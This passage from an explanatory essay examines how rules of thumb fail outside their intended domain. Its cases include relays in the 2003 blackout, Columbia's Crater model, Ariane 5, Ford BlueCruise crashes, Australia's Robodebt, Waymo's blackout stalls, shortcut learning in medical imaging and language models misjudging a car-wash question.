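Suppose zone 3 reaches to 65 ohms, roughly the impedance of 110 miles of such a line. Neither the heavy load nor the low voltage would trip the relay alone, but the two together would. They tend to occur together, because when one line drops out, its neighbours carry more power and the voltage in the area sags.

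These figures leave out the phase angle, how far the current lags behind the voltage. Real distance relays use it to help distinguish short circuits from customer load, because the current lags much more in a short circuit. But the lag also grows on lines that feed an area with low voltage, so the angle is least helpful in the conditions that produce the last row of the table.

### Sammis–Star and the cascade

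FirstEnergy, the utility serving Cleveland and Akron, lost its control-room alarms at about 14:14, according to BTW Media's account of the official chronology. The first of its 345-kilovolt lines to fail went out at 15:05:41, after touching a tree. Two more sagged into trees over the next 36 minutes. The power the three lines had carried shifted to the remaining lines, and the smaller lines around Akron began to fail.

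At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay disconnected the 345-kilovolt line between Sammis and Star. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that this line, unlike the three before it, had no fault. The relay tripped because high current and low voltage brought the line's apparent impedance within the relay's zone. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), calls this trip a "seminal event", after which failures began to spread beyond northeastern Ohio.

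Over the next five minutes, more zone 3 relays, and zone 2 relays set to reach almost as far, disconnected overloaded lines in Ohio and Michigan. Each trip shifted power to other lines and lowered their impedance. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that these relays were a common cause of the outage's rapid spread, and that nobody had time to stop it after Sammis–Star tripped.

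The rule left its domain in two of the ways described earlier. Low impedance now indicated overload rather than a fault, and many relays applied the same rule together. When the grid is lightly loaded, one relay that wrongly disconnects a line may do no harm, because other lines can carry its power.

A person watching the readings might have noticed that the impedance fell in steps as other lines failed and the load on Sammis–Star grew, whereas a short circuit would have brought it down instantly. They might also have known that an overload is less urgent, since a line takes minutes to overheat. The relay's one-second delay gives equipment nearer a fault time to act, but an overload easily outlasts it. Even so, people should not take over the relay's job. They would be far too slow to respond to real short circuits, and FirstEnergy's operators, without their alarms, had not realised how much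 of their network they had lost.

The investigators estimated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. It is less certain that a better relay setting alone would have done so. A badly overloaded line left in service may sag into a tree a few minutes later, although those minutes might have been useful. The relays also protected equipment that day by disconnecting it, and damaged transformers and generators would have made the recovery much longer.

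A similar failure occurred in November 1965, when a backup relay near Niagara Falls disconnected a line carrying more power than the relay's setting allowed for, and about 30 million people lost electricity. According to NERC's report on the 2003 blackout, utilities had repeated several failings that investigators identified after earlier blackouts, including poor tree trimming and operator training.

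NERC had utilities review their zone 3 settings and this time wrote the limit into a standard for *relay loadability*, which federal regulators approved in 2010. Under its best-known criterion, a relay must not trip a line that is carrying 150 percent of its rated current at 85 percent voltage and a phase angle of 30 degrees. For a line rated at 1,000 MVA at full voltage, this means the relay must not trip at that angle if the impedance is about 67 ohms (119 × 0.85 / 1.5) or more.

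This narrows the rule's condition, as Lenat recommended, and it has the drawback he described. A relay with a shorter reach may miss a real fault at the far end of the next line, so some lines need other backup protection. The standard also leaves some overlap. It would still allow the relay to trip in the table's 57-ohm case, because carrying 1,500 MVA at 85 percent voltage takes about 176 percent of the rated current.

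### Crater and the foam that hit Columbia

Nobody could override the relay at Sammis–Star in time. Earlier the same year, a computer model called Crater had produced a worrying result about damage to the space shuttle Columbia. Engineers had two weeks to consider the result, and they overrode it.

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after lift-off, a large piece of insulating foam broke away from the shuttle's external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Cameras on the ground recorded the impact but not the damage. The wing's underside had a covering of tiles to protect it from the heat of re-entry, and NASA's contractors used Crater to estimate how deeply debris would penetrate them. The model is a single equation, which engineers first developed in 1966 for tiny meteoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft and adapted to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985:

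depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × R^(1/6))

*L*, *d* and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and *V* is its speed at right angles to the surface. *V\** is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *R* are the tile's strength and density. The number 0.0195 comes from experiments. The equation gives a depth for debris of any size, and if the debris is three times as wide with the same proportions, the predicted depth triples.

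The experiments had covered a much smaller range. Engineers had fired projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches at single tiles. They had not tried anything larger because nobody believed larger debris could hit the shuttle.

| Quantity | Range checked for Crater | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | about 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
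| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

The foam was within the limits for speed, density and proportions, but it was three times too wide and had 400 times the volume of the largest test projectile. A program could easily have detected that a value was outside the calibrated range.

Crater predicted that the foam would have penetrated deeper than the tile's thickness, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction because the equation leaves out the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Crater had also overestimated the depth of damage in tests, so they regarded it as "conservative", meaning that its errors were on the safe side.

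The belief that the real damage would be less than Crater predicted was itself a rule of thumb. It summed up the results for small projectiles, and the engineers were applying it to a piece of foam 400 times larger. Wimsatt's claim that a heuristic's errors lean in a predictable direction doesn't help here, because predicting the direction requires understanding why the rule errs. The engineers knew only that Crater had overestimated the damage in the cases tested. The denser layer was a better reason to expect less damage, since it would absorb some of the foam's energy, but they had no test showing that it would absorb enough.

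The team reasoned in much the same way about the front edge of the wing, which was made of a hard material called reinforced carbon-carbon. They had a similar equation for it, calibrated in 1984 with small cylinders of ice. It indicated that debris arriving at more than 15 degrees would go through. The team worked out fifteen places where the foam might have struck, and one was on the front edge, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that it would not penetrate even at that angle. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the front edge further.

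Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. According to Spaceflight Now, the accident board found that the foam had critically damaged the front edge of the left wing, and that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for judging such damage. That July, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a panel from the front edge of another shuttle's wing, making a hole 40 centimetres across, Graham Warwick reported in Flight International. The damage surprised the testers. In an earlier test, the panel had cracked when only a corner of the foam block hit it, but this time the flat side hit. Crater's equation has no term for which side of the foam hits first.

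Crater's alarming figure was for the tiles, but the fatal hole was in the wing's front edge. If the engineers had believed the figure, they would have worried about the wrong part of the wing. It was more useful as a reason to inspect the wing. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit, and NASA staff made three separate requests for them, but the shuttle's managers declined to obtain them.

The managers relied on a rule of their own, that foam strikes were a matter for the repair crews. Foam had hit the shuttles throughout the programme, and they had always come home. At a review before the previous flight, a presentation gave the record as 112 flights without dangerous damage from foam. But only six earlier flights are known to have lost foam from the place where Columbia's came off, and staff had noticed only four of those losses at the time. Six safe returns are very weak evidence,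 because even if such a loss destroyed the shuttle 39 percent of the time, the chance of six in a row would be about one in twenty.

The problem was easy to notice, and the engineer who ran Crater had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam. He was trained on the model but had used it only twice before. The company had just moved this work from California to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced California team. The foam's unusual size was known, but the managers never received a full account of the assumptions behind the analysis, and most of the doubt had been left out by the time the result reached the people who could have ordered photographs.

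### Ariane 5 and a number that no longer fitted

Unlike Crater, the guidance software on the first Ariane 5 rocket had a built-in limit, and exceeding it destroyed the rocket about forty seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996.

The European engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, a reliable older rocket. One routine converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot be larger than 32,767. They had protected some other conversions against overflow but left this one unprotected to save processing time, because the value could not come near the limit on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, so the value became too large, the conversion failed, and the guidance unit shut down. Its backup, running identical software, had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted the unit's error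 message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

Once again a value had left its range, and the backup couldn't help because it was a copy. Shutting down a faulty unit and switching to a spare is a sound rule for random hardware faults, which rarely strike two units at once, but it doesn't work when both units' software contains the same wrong assumption. The routine wasn't needed after lift-off on Ariane 5. It had been kept from Ariane 4, where it was useful if a countdown stopped at the last moment.

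Nobody could have stepped in during the flight, but an engineer who compared the two rockets' planned trajectories beforehand might well have asked about the difference in speed. The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that nobody had tested the guidance unit on a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory. The software had worked so well on the older rocket that the test seemed unnecessary.

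### Why a car may ignore a stopped vehicle

Ariane's engineers thought the value that destroyed the rocket could not occur. The designers of Ford's BlueCruise knew their cars would encounter stopped vehicles, but decided that the cruise control should not slow down for them in some conditions.

Ford's BlueCruise steers the car along its lane, holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. On highways Ford has approved, drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. According to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US transport safety board (NTSB), when the Ford Mustang Mach-E is travelling above 65 mph, its cruise control follows a rule not to slow down for stationary vehicles, meaning those the car's sensors have never registered as moving.

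Radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects but much worse at telling a stopped car from a bridge or a road sign, because all of them approach at the speed of the car carrying the radar. Ford told the board it was worried about false alarms and the danger to other traffic if a car suddenly braked for no reason. The faster a car is going, the further ahead it has to detect objects, and the more likely it is to pick the wrong target.

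Some invented numbers show why the choice is reasonable. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the stationary objects a car's radar detects is a vehicle stopped in the car's lane, and that the system flags every such vehicle but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other objects. The car would then brake unnecessarily about 100 times for every real stopped vehicle, so only about 1 percent of its flags would be correct.

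Whether the system should brake on such a flag depends on how much harm it would do by braking needlessly and how much by failing to brake for a stopped car. Suppose needless braking does 10 units of harm. If the driver is alert, failing to brake may do only 1 unit, because she sees the car and brakes herself. By the threshold formula given earlier, the system should brake only if more than 10/11 of its flags, or 91 percent, are right, so it should leave the braking to her. If she is looking at her phone, the same failure could do 10,000 units of harm. The threshold then falls to about 0.1 percent, and the system should brake.

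The rule's intended domain therefore includes an attentive driver. When she stops watching, the rule is operating outside that domain because the consequences of a miss have changed, and the system cannot detect this from the radar data.

### Two crashes in 2024

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E using BlueCruise in San Antonio hit a stopped Honda at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and both of their drivers died. Both crashes happened at night. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away.

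The NTSB did not blame the cruise control's rule for either crash, although both cars were going faster than 65 mph. It describes the rule in its account of the car's equipment but does not mention it in its findings or statements of probable cause. For San Antonio, it gives the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system as the probable cause, and the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor. For Philadelphia, it gives the driver's impairment by alcohol and distraction as the probable cause, and her speed and Ford's failure to limit that speed as contributing factors.

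The data from Philadelphia suggest one reason for caution. The car's log covers the last two seconds before the impact. At first it shows a moving vehicle ahead, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped cars. Then it shows nothing until 0.4 seconds before the impact, when a stationary vehicle appears 15 metres away. Full emergency braking at that point would have reduced the car's speed by at most about 9 mph. So if the sensors first detected the stopped car that late, a cruise control that responded to stationary vehicles would have made almost no difference. But the log records only what the system had identified as the vehicle ahead, so it doesn't show whether the radar picked up the stopped car earlier and the software discarded it. There is no equivalent log from San Antonio because the module failed to save one.

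The Mach-E also has a separate emergency braking system, which is supposed to work for stationary vehicles at any speed. It brakes only when its confidence, based on combined camera and radar data, reaches 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia the confidence stayed at 0. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling at high speed in the dark. The car had done well in the standard safety tests, but the fastest tests with stopped vehicles were at about 50 mph. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what the system could do.

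People could do more, as other drivers showed on both nights. In San Antonio, the road was lit and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. The driver of a car ahead of the Ford changed lanes to avoid the Honda. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead also got past the stopped cars, although she then lost control and hit the barriers. The stopped cars would have been in view for at most 5 seconds at 71 mph, and for nearly 8 at the speed limit. The board thought an attentive driver keeping to the limit would probably have had time to react.

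### The rule for detecting attention

Because the cruise control's rule assumes an attentive driver, Ford put a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for more than 5 seconds continuously, the car sounds an alert. This coded rule also relies on a cue, using where the driver is looking to judge whether she is paying attention, and in both crashes the cue failed.

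The San Antonio driver was looking for a charging station on the car's screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for about one second, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. He had received two alerts in the last half-minute, but they did not keep his eyes on the road for long. Under Ford's rule, a brief glance at the road restarted the 5-second timer, so a driver could spend most of his time looking at the screen without setting off another alert. Such overreliance is a form of the automation bias described earlier.

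In Philadelphia, the camera's software recorded with high confidence that the driver was attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash. She was facing the windscreen, but a photograph the camera took three seconds into that period shows her holding what looks like a phone in line with the road. The system could not tell whether she was looking at the road or at an object in the same direction. It was also not designed to detect impairment, and the board estimated that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. A passenger would have noticed the phone immediately, and very likely the drinking as well.

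Ford pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. That is compatible with the board's criticisms, which were about the design. The system allowed hands-free driving through a work zone at far above the speed limit, and drivers could switch off emergency braking while using it. The owner's manual warned drivers to watch the road at all times and said that the cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system. But it did not tell them that above 65 mph the cruise control would not slow down for a stationary vehicle. The NTSB did not think that ignorance of the system's limits had caused either crash.

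The boundary may move as sensors improve. A federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires emergency braking to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must come on, but the standard sets no minimum reduction in speed. Partial braking could still save many lives. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62. It cites research suggesting that the lower impact speed would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. On the 2022 Mach-E, the version of BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel works at up to 113 mph, which is above the range the standard covers.

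## One rule applied to everyone at once: Robodebt and stalled robotaxis

Each of the two BlueCruise crashes involved one car using the system. When an organisation applies a rule to hundreds of thousands of people, or to a fleet of cars in one city, the number of cases alone can cause trouble, even if the system decides each case as a careful person once did.

One reason is that errors become *correlated*, meaning they occur together, as in the greenhouses that shared a weather forecast. Suppose a hundred benefits officers each misjudge one in five claims from people with irregular earnings. Most of these people get the right answer, and anyone who doesn't can ask for a second officer, who will probably correct the mistake. A program that can't handle irregular earnings gets all of these claims wrong, and running it again gives the same answer.

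Exceptions also arrive together. An office that can review ten exceptions a day can keep up with eight a day for years. If eighty arrive in one day, seventy are left over. Eight more still arrive every day after that, so the office can clear only two of the backlog a day and needs 35 days to catch up.

An organisation can avoid the backlog by treating every case as ordinary until the person affected proves otherwise. This shifts the checking to that person, who has less time and information than the organisation and no legal powers. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, worked this way.

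### Income averaging before 2015

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to the welfare department, and employers report each worker's pay to the tax office, often as a single figure for the financial year. The department had compared the two sets of figures for years before Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, later examined how the department made these comparisons. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview of the commission's findings.

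In those years, a mismatch only prompted further checks. Each year, staff picked the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers divided total income evenly among the fortnights only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the result matched their real income.

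Averaging is a reasonable rule of thumb when people use it like this. It gives the right answer for anyone on a steady wage, and asking the recipient was a way to check whether the wage had been steady.

### What the automated scheme removed

The government adopted the new scheme in its May 2015 budget and rolled out the online version in September 2016. It planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, about fourteen times as many as staff would have done by the old method. A computer compared the two sets of figures and sent the recipient a letter asking them to explain any difference online. If they did not reply, could not document a different pattern of earnings, or confirmed the employer's total, the computer averaged that total over the period the employer gave. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, and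 could add a 10 percent penalty.

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that the online phase involved "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts and notifying people of them. In Schauer's terms, averaging had become an entrenched rule.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and draws benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing in those months. Her employer reports A$26,000 for Australia's July-to-June financial year. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights and assigns her A$1,000 in each, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing. The table assumes a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

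| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not calculated | A$50 |

The computer calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of thirteen fortnights, a total of A$5,850. The penalty brings the demand to A$6,435, nearly all of the A$6,500 she was paid, but she owes nothing. The computer would have calculated no debt if her employer had reported that she worked from July to December, but employers only had to give the financial year.

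The rule can also miss real overpayments. A man on benefits all year who earned A$2,000 in one fortnight and concealed it should have lost his A$500 benefit for that fortnight. His earnings average A$77 a fortnight over the year, which is below the A$100 limit, so averaging shows no debt.

Both errors come from uneven earnings, and anyone who understood the rule could have predicted them. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed data for the Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings, particularly students, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year. People on a steady full-time wage seldom need benefits, so the scheme was averaging the incomes of a great many people outside the rule's domain.

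Expanding the reviews probably also lowered the base rate of substantial debts among the discrepancies reviewed. Staff had already examined the most suspicious files from each year, and the Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money that could be recovered. The remaining discrepancies were smaller or less suspicious.

### Who had to prove the exception

Recipients now had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their former employers had gone out of business, and others were unhelpful. An officer could have required employers to hand over their records, but recipients had no such power.

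Many people never learned that they had anything to prove. The letters went to the postal or online addresses on file, which former recipients might have stopped using years before. The designers also left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of the people sent letters made contact. At that rate, about 520,000 of the 866,857 planned reviews would have ended in averaging because the department received no response.

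The computer is only part of the explanation. In the 2015 pilots, staff handled the cases manually but still used the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied, so people following the new rule could make the same mistake as the machine. The harm came from no longer requiring confirmation, and automation made it easy to skip that check hundreds of thousands of times. The online system also had ordinary programming errors. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

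### The courts and the repayments

Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. A briefing for ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would need to change. The proposal sent to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the department would not change how it assessed income.

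The scheme continued until 2019, when two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court. One was Madeleine Masterton. The New Daily (2023) reports that she told the Commission she still did not know how her debt had arisen. The department dropped her debt before any ruling. It conceded the other case, brought by Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the court declared her debt invalid with both sides' consent. The government announced the same month that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

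By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry also found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

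In 2020 the government cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and settled a class action. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, but Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* calculates that 54 percent of the recipients got less than A$300. The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026, a Federal Court judge approved a second settlement, worth A$548.5 million. It includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each.

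SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that some litigation continues because the company that funded the class action has appealed over its own payout.

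### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Robodebt kept its review queue short by assuming that people who didn't reply had nothing to correct. Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, by contrast, could request help from a person and wait for an answer. When too many cars requested help at once, they were left waiting in the streets.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to about a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Under a coded rule, Waymo's cars treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its operations, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars got through more than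 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty with them. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

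Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that such stops can have many causes besides dark signals, including heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour, so the stop count overstates the number of cars waiting for confirmation. The company had initially refused to disclose the count, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

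*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Waymo's backlog added to the city's work on a day when emergency calls were 40 percent above average.

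The agency acknowledges that these records weren't meant to measure the effect of driverless cars, and that it is hard to separate that effect from the outage itself. The count is probably too low, because staff had more urgent things to do than write reports. The backlog can't explain every incident, because firefighters arriving at the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it.

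### Why the procedure worked at one junction

When the traffic lights are out at a single junction, a car can ask for confirmation, a remote worker looks at the scene and answers quickly, and the car moves on. A blackout might produce 600 of these requests in an hour. If they were spread over a week instead, the staff would get one about every 17 minutes.

Some invented numbers show what happens when they arrive together. Suppose 600 cars are in the affected area, and each needs one confirmation for every hour it spends moving. At first they send ten requests a minute. If the staff can answer only eight, a queue builds up. A waiting car sends no further requests, however, so the queue stops growing once the cars still moving send just eight a minute:

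waiting cars = all cars − (answers per minute / requests per minute from each moving car)

This gives 600 − 8 / (1/60), or 120 cars standing at junctions. With eight answers a minute, each car waits about 15 minutes. If bad connections halve the staff's speed to four answers a minute, the number of waiting cars triples to 360, and each waits 90 minutes. The calculation leaves out chance variation and the traffic jams that the waiting cars would cause.

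It is plausible that the staff also became slower. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals. The outage led the cars to send more requests, and it may also have made those requests harder to answer. In its filing, Waymo attributes the slow responses to the number of requests, and no public figures separate the two causes.

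Each car handled its own junction as intended, but the cars' decisions were no longer independent. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noticed that some of the stalled taxis were blocking other taxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard if the system and its remote staff treat every car separately.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests from its cars about dark signals. Waymo could also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they ask less often. This is a sensible repair because the cars were unsure for the same reason, so one piece of information could replace hundreds of separate answers.

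The drawback is that fewer crossings now get a human check. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the remote staff would have told a car to wait. If they nearly always approved the crossing, the reduction is very small, but neither Waymo's public account nor its filing gives the figure.

Others want more capacity instead. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who thinks the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would help with a surge of requests, but not if the cars can't reach them. San Francisco has asked state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet. After the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, gridlock involving Waymo cars led the mayor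 to call for statewide standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Does scale make errors easier to correct?

Applying one rule to everyone arguably makes its faults easier to correct and detect. A department whose officers average people's income carelessly has to retrain each of them, and some will go back to their old habits, whereas a company can correct a fault in a thousand cars with one update. An error that a program makes every time also leaves a clear pattern in the records, while a hundred officers' separate mistakes may look random.

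Waymo's response mostly supports this view. Its cars were visibly blocking streets, and people posted videos of them that evening. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted the company's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car in the way of a fire truck. Three days later, Waymo announced that it was changing the software across its fleet. But it had missed an earlier warning. On 8 June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

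Several people also recognised a clear pattern in Robodebt. *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (The New Daily, 2022) reports that Karen Harfield, a senior official in the department, told the Commission she knew by about September 2016 that averaging was reaching more people than intended. Public criticism was heavy by the end of that year. Whiteford warned about the averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. The scheme nevertheless ran until November 2019.

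Part of the reason is that its errors looked like successes. If the woman in the example had paid the A$5,850, the department would have recorded it as money recovered, just as if she had owed it. A taxi stuck in the middle of a junction was an obvious failure. Each household saw only its own letter, and the people who never received one could not complain. The department could have checked a few hundred averaged debts against employers' pay records, which it had the power to obtain, but it launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots.

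Appeals did not correct the rule either, because each one dealt with a single debt. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal his decisions, so those cases did not reach a higher body, and it went on averaging other people's income.

Officials also had reasons to leave the error alone, even though they could have corrected it quickly. The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, and correcting the rule would have meant admitting that the debts had no legal basis. The Commission found "dishonesty and collusion" meant to keep this hidden.

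Once the government stopped defending the method, its scale made the errors easier to correct. Every averaged debt had the same defect, so officials could cancel them all without investigating each person's earnings, which would have been impossible if thousands of officers had each used their own judgement. It took an outside court to bring about the cancellations. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that later reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes.

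## Rules of thumb that machine-learning systems acquire from data

When a greenhouse system learns from photographs to water beds whenever leaves droop, that rule exists only as a pattern in a great many numbers that no person chose. Nobody can read it directly, so people have to discover it by testing the system or examining its internal workings. The officials who ran Robodebt, by contrast, could read the rule that produced its debts, and lawyers could compare it with the law.

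### How training produces a rule

A machine-learning system is a formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. During training, a program runs the formula on examples with known answers, measures the error, and changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many repetitions the formula gives mostly correct answers, but the procedure does not distinguish cues that explain an answer from cues that merely accompany it.

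Training can even favour the wrong cue. Suppose that the colour of the soil in the grower's photographs predicts watering correctly 85 percent of the time, and that drooping leaves predict it 95 percent of the time because both summers were dry. Relying on the leaves gives a third as many errors, so training teaches the system to rely on them. In a wet summer, the leaves might be right only half the time. Testing the system on photographs held back from training would not reveal this, because those photographs come from the same two summers.

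*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions, such as real use. The paper named the learning of such rules *shortcut learning*.

### Chest X-rays from two hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images came from patients with pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images. A network could therefore do well just by recognising which hospital an image came from. A network trained to do this was right more than 99.9 percent of the time, helped by details such as the metal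 markers that radiographers place at the edge of the picture.

The researchers scored each network by the chance that it would rank a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The network trained on both sources scored 0.93 on new images from those sources, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.86 on the first test.

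Zech and colleagues then chose training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on the hospitals' own images. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score on the hospitals' own images rose, but its score in Indiana did not. This is good evidence that the network had learned to use the hospital as a cue because the base rates differed.

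Alex DeGrave and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks for detecting Covid-19 relied partly on text markers and the patient's position, and did much worse at new hospitals. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tried to stop networks from using signs of a patient's race, sex or age as shortcuts. This made the networks fairer at the hospitals that supplied the data, but the improvement often did not hold at others.

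Systems that read medical images can still be useful. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 29 percent more breast cancers than the standard reading by two radiologists and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to results published in 2025.

### Walk or drive?

Zech and colleagues could guess which cue to look for because they knew where the images came from. Language models learn from so much varied text that their users seldom know what to look for. One rule the models learn, to walk short distances, came to light in February 2026, when a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed.

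"If it's close, walk" is a sensible rule for buying coffee or posting a letter. Language models probably learn it from the many times their training text gives similar advice, though nobody has traced it to particular examples.

Opper, a company that sells access to language models, asked 53 of them the question that month. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 answered correctly on the first try, but only five did so in all ten runs of a second test. Thirty-three were wrong all ten times. Perplexity's Sonar answered correctly on the first try, and its stated reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It gave the same reason in the second test but recommended walking every time.

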